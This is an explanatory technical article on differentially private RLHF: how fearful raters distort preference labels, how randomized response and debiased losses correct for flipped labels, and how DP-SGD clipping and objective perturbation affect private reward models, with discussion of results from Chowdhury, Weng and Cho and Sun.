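If a share p of people prefer A and a fraction h of them hide it by reporting B, the reported ranking reverses when h exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). Close questions are therefore the easiest to get wrong. If 80% of people prefer A, more than 37.5% of them have to hide it to reverse the ranking, compared with about 17% if 60% prefer A and about 9% if 55% do.

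Opponents of the tax may also be afraid. If a quarter of them reported A in the second example, the share for A would rise from 45% to 55%, and the ranking would be correct again. When both sides misreport their preferences at the same rate, below one half, the reported gap between A and B shrinks but never changes sign. The ranking reverses only if one side is more afraid than the other, which seems likely on questions where one opinion is riskier to hold.

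### Why the trainer cannot correct for it

More labels from the same raters don't remove a bias, so the share for A in the first example stays near 60%. In the second, more labels make the trainer less likely to get the ranking right. With 100 labels, A still has a 13% chance of winning a majority through random variation, which would give the trainer the right ranking. With 1,000 labels, that chance is below one in a thousand.

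A trainer who knew the hiding rate could recover the true share by solving the formula for p. If 60% of labels favour A and a quarter of A's supporters hid their preference, the true share is 0.60 / 0.75, or 80%. But the trainer can't work out this rate from the labels alone, however many there are. The same 60% would result if 60% of raters preferred A and none hid it, or if all of them preferred A and 40% hid it.

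Guessing the rate is risky. In the first example, a guess of 15% gives a reward gap of 0.88, while a guess of 35% gives 2.48. No single guess would suit a whole dataset, because people hide more on some topics than on others and some groups have more to fear. Because a reward model scores answers by features they share, if supporters of the school tax hide their views, answers in favour of other taxes may also receive lower scores, even on prompts where everybody was honest.

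The usual checks on data quality are unlikely to reveal that raters are hiding their preferences out of fear of misuse. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose testing whether raters answer consistently when a question is repeated or reworded. They divide responses into four types, ranging from answers with no real preference behind them to genuine preferences, but none covers deliberate hiding. They acknowledge that consistency checks miss raters who interpret a criterion such as "helpful" unusually but consistently. For the same reason, the checks would miss a rater who hides a preference by picking the safe answer every time.

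Their data also show that the concealment model is too simple, because it assumes that each rater has a settled preference to report or hide. For many comparisons, a rater may not have one. In the PRISM dataset, when the same person scored two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in one in five pairs.

Testing the reward model on labels held back from training doesn't help either, because those labels contain the same distortion. In the second example, a reward model that wrongly ranks B first agrees with 55% of the held-back labels, while one with the correct ranking agrees with only 45%. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows that such tests can reveal little even about large errors. Wu deliberately corrupted training labels, and it took between a sixth and a third of them to halve the reward signal. Standard accuracy, the share of answer pairs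 a reward model ranks correctly, hardly changed.

A developer would need outside evidence to learn the hiding rate, such as labels collected under conditions that make raters more or less afraid. Whether a formal privacy guarantee changes how afraid raters are is a separate empirical question.

### When frightened raters give no label

When frightened raters abstain, the labels the trainer receives are still true, but they leave out those raters' preferences. Suppose 80 out of 100 raters prefer A, and a quarter of those 80 close the page out of fear. The trainer receives 60 labels for A and 20 for B, so 75% of labels favour A. This is much closer to the true 80% than the 60% that would result if the frightened raters picked B.

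| Raters who prefer A | What a quarter of them do | Labels for A | True reward gap | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Report B | 60% | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 80% | Give no label | 75% | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| 60% | Report B | 45% | 0.41 | −0.20 |
| 60% | Give no label | 53% | 0.41 | 0.12 |

A false label does more damage than an abstention because it takes a vote from A and gives it to B, whereas an abstention only takes one from A. If a is the share of A's supporters who abstain and b the share of B's supporters who do, the learned gap equals the true gap plus ln((1 − a) / (1 − b)). In both examples this lowers the gap by 0.29. If both sides abstain at the same rate, the term is zero and abstention only reduces the number of labels. For abstention to reverse the ranking when 60% prefer A, more than a third of A's supporters would have to abstain while all of B's supporters answered.

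Abstention is also easier to detect, because the developer may know how many people saw the two answers. If 100 did, and 60 picked A, 20 picked B and 20 picked neither, the true share who prefer A must lie between 60% and 80%. The developer can't calculate such a range when frightened people report the opposite of what they think. But the range is often too wide to be useful for feedback buttons, because few users click them. If only five people in 100 do, the true share could be almost anything.

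Most missing clicks are not caused by fear. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily users were more likely than others to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so the preferences of habitual users already count for more. A developer can partly correct for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. For example, it could give more weight to labels from older users, since Pew Research Center found that 77% of Americans aged 65 or over never use chatbots, compared with 34% of those under 30. But the developer would need to know its raters' ages, which people worried about their data may not want to reveal. The correction also fails if, within an age group, supporters of the tax are more likely than opponents to withhold their labels.

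Users who avoid a topic altogether leave even less evidence in the data. If people with an addiction don't ask a chatbot about it, the developer gets few labels about addiction, mostly from people without one, and no unlabeled pairs of answers to show that preferences are missing. The reward model then has to extrapolate from other subjects to score the answers that matter most to the people who stayed away.

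Opting out removes a person's harmless labels along with the sensitive ones. But the number of people who use a product's privacy settings is a poor measure of fear. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites research in which few users changed these settings and many misunderstood what opting out of training does. The most worried people may never become users. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) notes that users of conversational agents tend to have fewer privacy concerns than non-users. A developer that surveys its own raters could find little fear because the people most likely to hide their preferences are missing from the sample.

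## How can a reward model learn from labels that were randomly flipped?

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner published randomized response, a survey technique meant to eliminate the bias that arises when frightened respondents give evasive answers. Respondents randomize their own answers, and the researcher corrects for the randomness in the totals.

For preference labels, the report that the rater's software sends to the trainer matches her label with probability

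k = e^epsilon / (1 + e^epsilon) = sigmoid(epsilon).

The proof that this satisfies epsilon-label DP takes two lines:

- Whichever answer the rater prefers, each possible report has probability k or 1 − k.
- Changing her preference therefore changes the probability of a report by a factor of at most k / (1 − k) = e^epsilon.

Delta is zero, and any larger k would break the bound. A more elaborate scheme would not give the trainer more information because, as Weng, He and Zhou (2026) point out in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, every locally private procedure for a single bit amounts to randomized response followed by further processing of the report.

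The software has to randomize each label only once and store the result. If it randomized the label again every time the trainer read it, the most common result would soon reveal the true label. The trainer can reuse the stored result any number of times, because post-processing does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

### What uncorrected flips do to the reward

At epsilon = 1, the software keeps 73.1% of labels. Suppose again that 80% of raters prefer answer A, which argues for the school tax. The share of reports for A is then

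0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.639.

If a trainer ignores the flips and minimizes the usual log-loss, the reward model learns a reward gap of ln(0.639 / 0.361), or 0.57, instead of 1.39. A still ranks above B because the flips affect both sides equally. But with eta = 3 in the last training step, the language model produces A 5.5 times as often as B instead of 64 times as often, so B makes up 15% of answers instead of less than 2%.

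Could the trainer just raise eta to make up for this? That would work if flips shrank every gap by the same proportion, but they shrink large gaps much more than small ones:

| Raters who prefer A | True reward gap | Reports for A | Uncorrected gap | Part of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 54.6% | 0.19 | 46% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 63.9% | 0.57 | 41% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 70.8% | 0.89 | 30% |
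| 99% | 4.60 | 72.6% | 0.98 | 21% |

At most 73.1% of reports are expected to favour an answer, however popular it is, so the uncorrected gap levels off at ln(0.731 / 0.269), which equals epsilon. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a looser general bound, that the log-odds of the reports are at most k times the log-odds of the true labels. For the 80% question, this allows a gap of up to 1.01.

The uneven shrinkage also means the reports no longer follow the Bradley-Terry model, even if the true labels do. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B, and 80% prefer B to a third answer, C. The two gaps of 1.39 add up to 2.77, so 94% should prefer A to C. After the flips, the three gaps become 0.57, 0.57 and 0.87. The first two add up to 1.14 instead of 0.87, so no set of three scores fits all the reports.

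### Inverting a known flip rate

If p is the true share for A and q the expected share of reports for A, then

q = (1 − k) + (2k − 1) × p, and so p = (q − (1 − k)) / (2k − 1).

With q = 0.639 this gives 0.370 / 0.462, or 80%. The flip rate, unlike the hiding rate, is known because the software sets it. The developer can publish it because the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on keeping it secret.

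The formula must use the actual flip rate. If the software had run at epsilon = 0.5 while the trainer believed it was 1, the formula would give 66% instead of 80%. A developer that lets raters choose their own epsilon therefore has to store the value with each report.

Dividing by 0.462 also multiplies sampling error by 2.2. With 100 reports on the tax question, the recovered share has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, compared with 4 for 100 true labels. The formula can even give an impossible share, such as 106% if 76 of the 100 reports happen to favour A.

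The bigger obstacle is that the formula takes a share as input, but a developer often has only one label for each pair of answers. The trainer therefore has to build the correction into the loss, which it computes separately for each reported label.

### Maximum likelihood with the flip built in

Maximum likelihood means choosing the weights that make the observed data most probable. Minimizing the ordinary log-loss does this for true labels. For reports, which may have been flipped, the obvious change is to have the model predict the report instead of the true label.

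Chowdhury and colleagues do this for their reward model, a weighted sum of known features. If x is the list of differences between A's features and B's, and w is the list of weights, then the reward gap is w·x and the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is p = sigmoid(w·x). The predicted probability of a report for A is q = (1 − k) + (2k − 1) × p, as before. The loss is −ln q when the report is for A and −ln(1 − q) when it is for B.

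On the tax question, this loss is smallest when q matches the 63.9% of reports that favour A, which happens at p = 80%. The learned gap is then 1.39, with no shrinkage. However, Chowdhury and colleagues proved an error bound for this estimator only when epsilon is greater than 2LB. Here L is the maximum length of an answer's feature vector and B is the maximum length of the weight vector, so no reward can exceed LB in absolute value.

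The condition is needed because the proof requires a strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards everywhere like a bowl, so that weights with nearly the lowest loss must lie close to the best weights. The ordinary log-loss has this shape as long as the rewards are bounded. With the flip built in at epsilon = 1, even the least expected report has a 26.9% chance of occurring, so the loss for a single report always lies between 0.31 and 1.31. The loss curve therefore flattens out at both ends and can't be strongly convex everywhere.

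The second derivative shows that the loss for a report of A curves upwards only where the reward gap is above −epsilon/2, and the loss for a report of B only where the gap is below epsilon/2. For both losses to curve upwards on every pair, epsilon must exceed twice the largest absolute gap, which is the theorem's condition up to a constant factor.

This restriction is severe. The tax question, with its gap of 1.39, would need an epsilon above 2.77, at which the software keeps 94% of labels. A question on which 99% of raters agree would need an epsilon above 9.2, and a single report could then change a guesser's odds by a factor of nearly 10,000.

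### The debiased loss

Chowdhury and colleagues therefore designed a second loss. Let loss(A) = −ln p and loss(B) = −ln(1 − p) be the ordinary log-losses for a label of A or B. For each report, the debiased loss is

k × loss(reported answer) − (1 − k) × loss(other answer).

The second term subtracts what the flips add on average. Suppose the rater truly prefers A. The report is A with probability k and B with probability 1 − k, so the expected debiased loss is

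k × [k × loss(A) − (1 − k) × loss(B)] + (1 − k) × [k × loss(B) − (1 − k) × loss(A)].

The loss(B) terms cancel, leaving (k² − (1 − k)²) × loss(A), which equals (2k − 1) × loss(A). The same holds with A and B exchanged. So the debiased loss, averaged over the flips, is the loss on the true labels multiplied by 2 sigmoid(epsilon) − 1, which is 0.462 at epsilon = 1. Because this factor is a positive constant, it doesn't change where the minimum is.

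For example, suppose a model already has the right gap of 1.39, so that loss(A) is 0.22 and loss(B) is 1.61. For a rater who prefers A, the debiased loss is −0.27 if the software keeps her label and 1.12 if the software flips it. The software keeps the label 73.1% of the time and flips it 26.9% of the time, so the average debiased loss is 0.10, which is 0.462 × 0.22.

This loss is convex for every epsilon above zero. The reason is that loss(B) − loss(A) is just the reward gap, a straight line with no curvature. The debiased loss can therefore be rewritten as

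(2k − 1) × loss(reported answer) − (1 − k) × (reward gap in favour of the reported answer).

The first part is the usual log-loss, scaled down. The second part pushes the model towards the reported answer with constant strength, which offsets the shrinkage.

The drawback of that push is that the debiased loss on a single report falls without limit as the gap in favour of the reported answer grows, whereas the ordinary log-loss can't fall below zero. If more than 73.1% of the reports on a question favour A, as when the inversion formula gave 106%, the loss on that question has no minimum. Chowdhury and colleagues prevent this by limiting the length of the weight vector to B. They also train only the last layer. If a developer trained the whole of a large network, it could fit each report separately and drive the loss down without limit.

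Chowdhury and colleagues cite a similar loss from 2013 for classification with noisy labels, and a similar training step from 2021 for private labels in general. The earlier results bound how well the trained model does on new data, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues bound the estimation error.

### Training in one pass

Chowdhury and colleagues note that finding the exact minimum is impractical, even without privacy. They instead use stochastic gradient descent, which looks at one comparison at a time and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on that comparison.

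Write y = 1 if the rater's true label is A and y = 0 if it is B, and let r be the report, coded in the same way. For a true label, the gradient of the log-loss is (p − y) × x, the predicted probability minus the label, times the feature differences. The gradient of the debiased loss simplifies to

(q − r) × x,

which has the same form, with the predicted and actual report in place of the predicted and actual label. For a given y, the average of r over the flips is (1 − k) + (2k − 1) × y. Since q = (1 − k) + (2k − 1) × p, subtracting one from the other gives

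average gradient = (2k − 1) × (p − y) × x.

This is the gradient on the true label, multiplied by 2 sigmoid(epsilon) − 1. Each step therefore points in the right direction on average, although the trainer never sees y. The complete algorithm is short:

1. Set all the weights to zero.
2. Take the next comparison and its report, and compute p and then q from the current weights.
3. Subtract a step size times (q − r) × x from the weights.
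4. If the weights now lie outside the allowed set, for example because their length exceeds B, move them to the nearest point inside it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every comparison has had one turn, then output the weights.

The tax question shows the effect of replacing p with q. At the correct gap of 1.39, q is 0.639, so a report for A raises the gap in proportion to 0.361 and a report for B lowers it in proportion to 0.639. Since 63.9% of reports favour A, these changes cancel and the gap stays at 1.39. With the ordinary gradient, the proportions would be 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. These balance only if 80% of reports favour A, so the gap would fall back towards 0.57.

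An implementation of the algorithm should use the step size from the proof. The printed theorem gives a constant, 1/(gamma × kappa), but the proof divides this by 2k − 1 and by the number of comparisons so far. The steps therefore shrink as training goes on, and they are larger overall when flips are more frequent, which makes up for the smaller average gradient. Gamma is a lower bound on the slope of the sigmoid over the allowed reward gaps. Kappa measures how well the comparisons cover the features and must be above zero. If the two answers in a pair never differed in their attitude to taxes, for instance, no number of reports would be enough to estimate how much raters care about it. Chowdhury and colleagues used a fixed step size of 0.1 in their simulations.

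### A second verdict on maximum likelihood

Randomly flipping labels moves their log-odds closer to zero. The maximum likelihood estimator shrinks its predictions by the same amount, so the rewards it learns are not shrunk. The smaller log-odds, one of the reasons Chowdhury and colleagues gave for concluding that maximum likelihood was ill-suited to flipped labels, are therefore a weak objection. The condition on epsilon was the more serious problem, and later work has removed it.

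Weng and colleagues, who include Zhou from the earlier paper, prove that maximum likelihood with the flip built in achieves a near-optimal error rate for every epsilon above zero. They attribute the earlier restriction to the method of proof and not to the loss. Their argument has two steps and never uses convexity:

- The reports are ordinary data from a known kind of model, the one that predicts q. A standard result for the log-loss then shows that the estimated q is close to the true q on average.
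- Because q = (1 − k) + (2k − 1) × p, any error in q becomes an error in p when divided by 2k − 1. At epsilon = 1, an error of one percentage point in q means an error of 2.2 points in p.

A further step converts errors in probability into errors in reward. This multiplies the error bound by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, because when a probability is near 0 or 1, a tiny change in it corresponds to a large change in reward. The bounds for the debiased loss contain a similar factor.

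The two estimators are also closer than they look. The gradient of private maximum likelihood is the debiased gradient, (q − r) × x, multiplied by

(2k − 1) × p × (1 − p) / (q × (1 − q)).

At epsilon = 1, this factor is 0.46 for a pair with no reward gap, 0.32 at a gap of 1.39 and 0.02 at a gap of 4.6. Both methods adjust the weights until predicted and actual reports agree, but maximum likelihood gives little influence to pairs on which the model predicts near unanimity. This is reasonable because the reports provide little information about the exact size of such gaps. In the table above, raising support from 95% to 99% changes the share of reports by less than two percentage points.

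Weng and colleagues compared the losses on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired answers, using 1,442 pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. They trained GPT2-large, an old and small language model, directly on reports at epsilon = 0.5, which leaves 62% of labels unflipped. Another language model then compared its answers to 170 new prompts with those of the same model before preference training. The trained model's win rate was 61.5% with maximum likelihood, 62.0% with the debiased loss, and 61.6% with a third method, which rescales each report so that its average over the flips equals the true label, then fits the results by least squares. The standard deviation over five runs was between 2 and 3 points, so these differences are too small to rank the methods. The experiment had no run with uncorrected labels, so it doesn't show how much any of the corrections helped.

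So the remaining reason to use the debiased loss is convenience. The guarantee for maximum likelihood applies to the weights with the lowest loss overall, and gradient descent may not find them when that loss isn't convex. The debiased loss has a simple algorithm and a proof that one pass through the data is enough.

### Choosing among K answers

Some developers show raters more than two answers and ask them to pick the best. Chowdhury and colleagues extend the method to K answers with the Plackett-Luce model, in which the probability of choosing an answer is proportional to e^reward. When K = 2, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

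When the rater chooses among K answers, the software reports the true choice with probability e^epsilon / (e^epsilon + K − 1), and each of the other answers with probability 1 / (e^epsilon + K − 1). The ratio of these probabilities is again e^epsilon, so the privacy proof doesn't change. But the report is correct less often as K grows, because the choice can be changed to any of the other answers. At epsilon = 1, the report is correct 73% of the time with two answers, 48% with four and 23% with ten.

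Suppose 70% of raters think the first of four answers is best, 20% the second, and 5% each the third and fourth. The expected shares of reports are 38.5%, 23.5%, 19.0% and 19.0%. The answers stay in the same order, and the trainer can recover the true shares by inverting the formula, as with two answers.

Training works in the same way too. For each report, the trainer computes the gradient of the log-loss on the reported answer, then subtracts 1 / (e^epsilon + K − 1) times the sum of the log-loss gradients for all K answers. On average over the flips, the result is the gradient on the true choice multiplied by

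(e^epsilon − 1) / (e^epsilon + K − 1).

At epsilon = 1, this factor is 0.46 for two answers, 0.30 for four and 0.15 for ten, so the useful part of each step shrinks as the number of answers grows. A true choice among ten answers gives the trainer more information than a true choice between two, but the flips remove more of it.

The method covers only the rater's favourite, not a full ranking. Four answers have 24 possible rankings. If the software treated each ranking as one option, it would report the true one only 11% of the time at epsilon = 1.

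Chowdhury and colleagues state that a similar error bound holds for Thurstone's model of paired comparisons, which replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The cancellation that removes the effect of the flips works for any such model, but the debiased loss isn't always convex for Thurstone's because loss(B) − loss(A) is no longer a straight line.

### Preferences hidden before the flip

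All these methods recover the labels that raters submitted to the software, so if a rater prefers A but submits B, the correction restores B.

In the earlier example, a quarter of A's supporters pick B out of fear, so 60% of raters submit A instead of 80%. At epsilon = 1, random flipping lowers the share of reports favouring A to 54.6%. Correcting for the random flips brings the estimate back to 60%, which gives the same distorted reward gap of 0.41 as without any privacy.

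Weng and colleagues analyse a general version of this case, in which each label has a probability alpha of coming from some unknown bad source instead of the rater's real preference. In the example, alpha is 1/4 and the source always produces B. They prove an error bound for the least-squares method that has two parts. One comes from sampling and the random flips, and shrinks as the number of labels grows. The other is proportional to alpha and doesn't shrink. They argue from known limits on simpler problems that no other method could improve on this dependence on alpha. It is an open question whether maximum likelihood has a comparable guarantee when some labels are false.

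False labels do more damage if they enter after the random flip than before it. Suppose all raters submit their real preferences, so that 63.9% of reports should favour A, but a quarter of the reports for A are changed to B before they reach the trainer. A's share falls to 47.9%, which the inversion formula converts to 45%, so the trainer ranks B first. The same amount of falsification before the flip would have left A ahead with 60%. The correction magnifies the false reports along with the true ones, so the part of Weng and colleagues' bound that more data can't reduce grows by a factor of 1/(2k − 1), or 2.2 at epsilon = 1.

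A frightened rater could cause this herself. If the software shows her that it is about to send A, she may change it to B, even if she trusted the process enough to submit her real preference. A developer could prevent this by hiding the outgoing label from her, but she would then have to trust that the software flips labels as often as it should.

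## How is noise added when the trainer holds the true labels?

In the central model, raters send their true labels and trust the trainer to add the noise. The trainer only has to hide how much any one label changes the finished reward model, which is usually a small amount among thousands of labels, whereas randomized response has to hide each label separately. The trainer can add noise to the loss once or add it at each training step.

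### Adding noise to the loss

Chowdhury and colleagues achieve central label DP by adding noise to the loss, a technique called objective perturbation. Their reward model is still a weighted sum of known features. The trainer looks for the weights w that minimize

(sum of the log-losses on the true labels) + (beta/2) × |w|² + z·w.

Here z is a list of random numbers, one per weight, which the trainer draws once and keeps secret. Each comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

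sigma = L × √(8 ln(2/delta) + 4 epsilon) / epsilon,

where L is again the maximum length of an answer's feature vector. For epsilon = 1 and a delta of one in a million, sigma is about 11 times L. The term z·w tilts the loss in a random direction, which moves its minimum. The quadratic penalty, (beta/2) × |w|², keeps the loss curved in every direction so that it has exactly one minimum. Chowdhury and colleagues only require beta to be positive.

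Why does this protect a label? At a minimum inside the allowed set of weights, the slope of the loss is zero, so

(sum of (p − y) × x over all pairs) + beta × w + z = 0,

with p, y and x standing for the predicted probability of A, the true label and the feature differences, as before. Suppose an outsider sees the finished weights and knows every label except one. For each possible value of that label, the outsider can calculate which z would have produced these weights. The two values of z differ by that pair's x, which is at most 2L long. Gaussian noise with standard deviation sigma makes both values almost equally plausible, within the limits set by epsilon and delta.

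The tax question shows how little this changes the training. Suppose there is one feature, worth 1/2 for answer A and −1/2 for answer B, so that the single weight equals the reward gap and L is 1/2. Then sigma is about 5.5. With 100 labels, 80 of them for A, and leaving out the penalty, the equation gives

p = (80 − z) / 100.

In effect, the trainer adds noise of about 5.5 to the count of 80 and then fits the reward as usual. With 10,000 labels and a count of 8,000, the noise is still about 5.5, so it moves the share for A by only about 0.05 percentage points.

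The penalty biases the weights towards zero, but this bias also shrinks as data accumulates. With beta = 1, the learned gap is 1.31 instead of 1.39 at 100 labels, and within 0.001 of the true value at 10,000 labels.

The privacy guarantee holds only at the exact minimum of the loss. In practice, training usually stops near it, where the slope isn't quite zero, and the remaining slope may depend on the labels. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the trainer can fix this by adding more noise to the finished weights. Their proof also relies on a convex loss, so it doesn't cover a deep network whose layers all change during training.

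### Adding noise to every step

DP-SGD works for any model that a developer can train by gradient descent. It goes as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of records, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss separately for each record in the batch.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C, without changing its direction.
4. Average these gradients and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to C.
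5. Move the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the noisy average.
6. Repeat for a planned number of steps.

Step 3, called clipping, multiplies a gradient g by C/|g| if g is longer than C and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Without this limit, a single unusual record could move the weights by any amount, and the developer couldn't know in advance how much noise would hide its effect. A record's prompt, answers and label affect training only through its gradient, so DP-SGD can provide tuple-level DP.

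Each step uses the data again, so the privacy losses add up. In one of Cho and Sun's experiments, two passes through 32,000 records in batches of about 64 take 1,000 steps. If the losses were simply added, keeping the total epsilon at 1 would leave each step an epsilon of only 0.001. Real training needs much less noise than this implies, because each record has only a 0.2% chance of being in any given batch and an outsider doesn't know which batches included it. Cho and Sun use Opacus, a software library that calculates the noise from the developer's target epsilon and delta, the number of passes, the batch size and C.

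### Why clipping causes bias

The added noise averages zero, so it doesn't change the average step, although clipping does, as the tax question shows.

At the correct reward gap of 1.39, each label for A has a gradient of −0.2 and each label for B has a gradient of 0.8. Over 100 labels, these gradients cancel and the weight doesn't change.

Suppose C is 0.5. The gradients for A are short enough to pass unchanged, but clipping shortens those for B from 0.8 to 0.5. The total is −16 + 10 = −6, so the weight keeps moving in favour of A. It settles where 80 × (1 − p) equals 20 × 0.5, at p = 87.5%. The learned gap is then 1.95 instead of 1.39, and with C = 0.2 it would be 2.94.

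Adding more labels in the same proportions would not correct this error. Clipping exaggerates the majority here because the minority's labels, to which the model assigns the lowest probability, have the largest gradients. In other datasets, clipping may instead reduce the influence of pairs whose answers differ a lot in their features. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the data, which makes it hard to correct afterwards.

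Raising C removes the bias, but the noise grows in proportion to C. In this example no gradient can be longer than 1, so C = 1 clips nothing but adds twice as much noise as C = 0.5. A developer who knows the maximum gradient length can set C to that value, which avoids the bias without adding more noise than necessary.

### Spending the privacy budget on the reward model

Cho and Sun build their method around a case where this maximum is known. They freeze a pretrained language model and train only a linear layer on top of it, the reward head. For one record, the gradient is

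−(1 − p) × (features of the chosen answer − features of the rejected answer),

where p is now the predicted probability of the choice that the rater made. The first factor is at most 1 in size. If a normalization step keeps every feature vector within length L, the difference is at most 2L long, and so is the gradient. Setting C = 2L then rules out clipping bias.

There is no such simple limit when DP-SGD trains the language model itself, for example with DPO. The gradient then depends on how the logarithm of each answer's probability changes with the model's parameters. It adds up over all the words of an answer and passes through many layers, so the developer has no convenient maximum to use for C. Cho and Sun argue that the change in the logarithm can be arbitrarily large because it involves dividing by the probability, which can be close to zero, but this reason is not sufficient, since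 in a standard language model the numerator usually shrinks along with the probability.

Choosing the final answers needs no further noise, because post-processing preserves differential privacy, as long as the frozen layers and the public language model were not trained on the protected records. If either was, it could leak text from those records no matter how much noise was added to the reward head.

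The private reward model can only choose among answers that the public model generates, so the quality of the chosen answer depends on the number of candidates. In one of Cho and Sun's examples, a user asks for the phone number of a named company executive. With two or four candidates, the reward model picked an invented phone number. With 8, 16 or 32, it picked a refusal, which the rater had preferred. More candidates require more computation for every prompt.

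### The bound on the trained model's shortfall

Cho and Sun also bound how much worse the final language model is than the best one possible. They measure each model's value as its expected true reward minus the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The shortfall is the difference between the highest possible value and the trained model's value. With *n* records and *d* reward weights, it is at most of the order of

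eta × (*d*/*n* + *d*/(*n*² epsilon²)),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The term *d*/*n* is the ordinary error from having a limited amount of data, and *d*/(*n*² epsilon²) is the cost of privacy.

The two terms are equal when *n* = 1/epsilon², which is 100 records for epsilon = 0.1 and 4 for epsilon = 0.5. With more records, the privacy term is smaller and falls faster. Cho and Sun prove a matching lower bound for epsilon up to 1 and more than about *d*/epsilon records, so no other method with the same privacy guarantee could have a better rate in that range, apart from logarithmic factors.

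These crossovers omit large logarithmic factors, without which privacy would seem to have almost no effect on accuracy for any realistic dataset. The proof multiplies the privacy term by ln²(*n*/delta) × ln(1/delta), which is about 5,500 for 32,000 records and delta = 0.00001. If all the other constants were equal, this would move the crossover for epsilon = 0.5 from 4 records to about 21,000. Because this is an upper bound, the actual loss of accuracy could be much smaller.

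The theorem also requires a minimum number of records, which depends on how well they cover the features. Since the feature differences are at most 2L long, even the best possible coverage requires at least 8*d* × ln(*d*/rho) records, where rho is the allowed chance that the bound fails. The reward head in Cho and Sun's language-model experiment has 2,048 weights besides a constant, so with rho at 5% the minimum is about 174,000 records, but the experiment used 32,000. The theorem also assumes that the developer computes the new answer probabilities exactly, while the experiment tests only the reward model. So the bound explains why the loss from privacy shrinks with more data, but it can't predict the accuracy in this experiment.

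### What happened in the experiments

Cho and Sun first tested their method on artificial data with seven features and known true rewards. They compared it with two methods that use DP-SGD to train the language model, or in this test a simpler stand-in. The first, private DPO, trains directly on the preference records. The second, two-stage private RLHF, trains a private reward model on half of the records, then privately trains the policy, the rule that chooses answers, on the other half.

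The table shows how often the trained policy was worse than the untrained one, over 30 runs with 1,000 records and epsilon = 1.

| Eta | Private reward model only | Private DPO | Two-stage private RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 100% | 47% |
| 1 | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

At eta = 0.5, where the penalty for drifting is strongest, private DPO did harm in every run. Cho and Sun tried setting the clipping limit C to L, 2L and 4L in this setting. Both methods with private policy training got worse as C rose, because the extra noise outweighed any reduction in bias.

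The paper's method isn't always better. With only 100 records and eta = 0.5, it was worse than no training in 87% of runs. With 100 records and eta = 2, its average shortfall was 0.32, compared with 0.18 for private DPO. A large eta magnifies errors in the reward, and with so few records those errors are large. With 1,000 records, its shortfall was smaller than private DPO's, at 0.07 compared with 0.09.

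For the test on real preferences, Cho and Sun used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of dialogues with pairs of answers, and Gemma-2B-IT, a small open model from Google. They trained on 32,000 pairs and tested on 8,000 others. The private reward model had 2,049 trainable parameters, while the two policy-training methods adjusted 102,400 parameters in the last block of the language model. The results are averages over three runs with delta = 0.00001.

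| Method | Measure | Epsilon = 0.5 | Epsilon = 1 | Epsilon = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | Chosen answer has the higher reward | 58.93% | 59.44% | 59.69% |
| Private DPO | Chosen answer has the higher probability | 51.86% | 51.92% | 51.99% |
| Two-stage private RLHF | Chosen answer has the higher probability | 53.02% | 52.85% | 52.82% |

The two groups are scored by different measures, and the one for policy training is a poor test of what DPO learns. A score close to the 50% expected from guessing therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned almost nothing from private policy training. The measure uses the probability of the whole answer, which tends to be lower for longer answers because every extra word reduces it. DPO's implied reward, which compares the probabilities before and after training, removes much of the effect of length and would have been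 more comparable to the private reward model's score. Cho and Sun also don't report how the untrained Gemma model does on their probability measure, so 52% could be an improvement, a decline or no change.

Neither measure evaluates the answers users would see. A reward model that ranks 59% of pairs correctly may or may not pick good answers from a large set of candidates.

### How much of the error comes from privacy?

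Cho and Sun don't report how accurate the same reward model is without privacy. The nearest available comparison is in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026), which reports 66% accuracy for a linear reward model on the same family of dialogues, and 62% for GPT-2, a small language model, with all its layers trained as a reward model. Gao and Yang don't state whether privacy noise was present in this test. They also used different features and had access to about 160,000 training pairs, five times as many as Cho and Sun. The difference between 59% and 66% therefore doesn't show how much accuracy is lost to privacy.

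Raising epsilon from 0.5 to 2 reduces the noise considerably but improves accuracy by only 0.76 points, about as much as it varies between runs. Cho and Sun conclude that the frozen features limit accuracy more than the noise does.

Clipping could also explain part of this. The theory sets C to 2L, but the listed clipping limit for the Gemma experiment is 1, with no mention of scaling the features to match. If the 2,048 numbers in a feature vector typically have a magnitude of around 1, the vector's norm is about 45, and many gradients would exceed the limit. Clipping them would introduce a bias that remains at any epsilon, so accuracy would level off in the same way. Two more runs on the same features, one with clipping but no noise and one with neither, would separate the two explanations.

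### Privatizing every stage

Earlier work added noise throughout RLHF. Fan Wu, Inan and colleagues adapted the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO to differential privacy in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2024). PPO normally makes several passes over each batch of answers. This complicates the privacy accounting, because the extra privacy from choosing batches at random no longer applies directly when training reuses a batch. They therefore limited PPO to one pass over each batch.

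Cho and Sun object that a developer who uses the same preference data in both stages has to divide either the records or the privacy budget between the two stages. In their bound, halving the records doubles the ordinary error of the reward model and quadruples the privacy term. Keeping all the records but halving epsilon quadruples only the privacy term. Policy training then adds its own noise.

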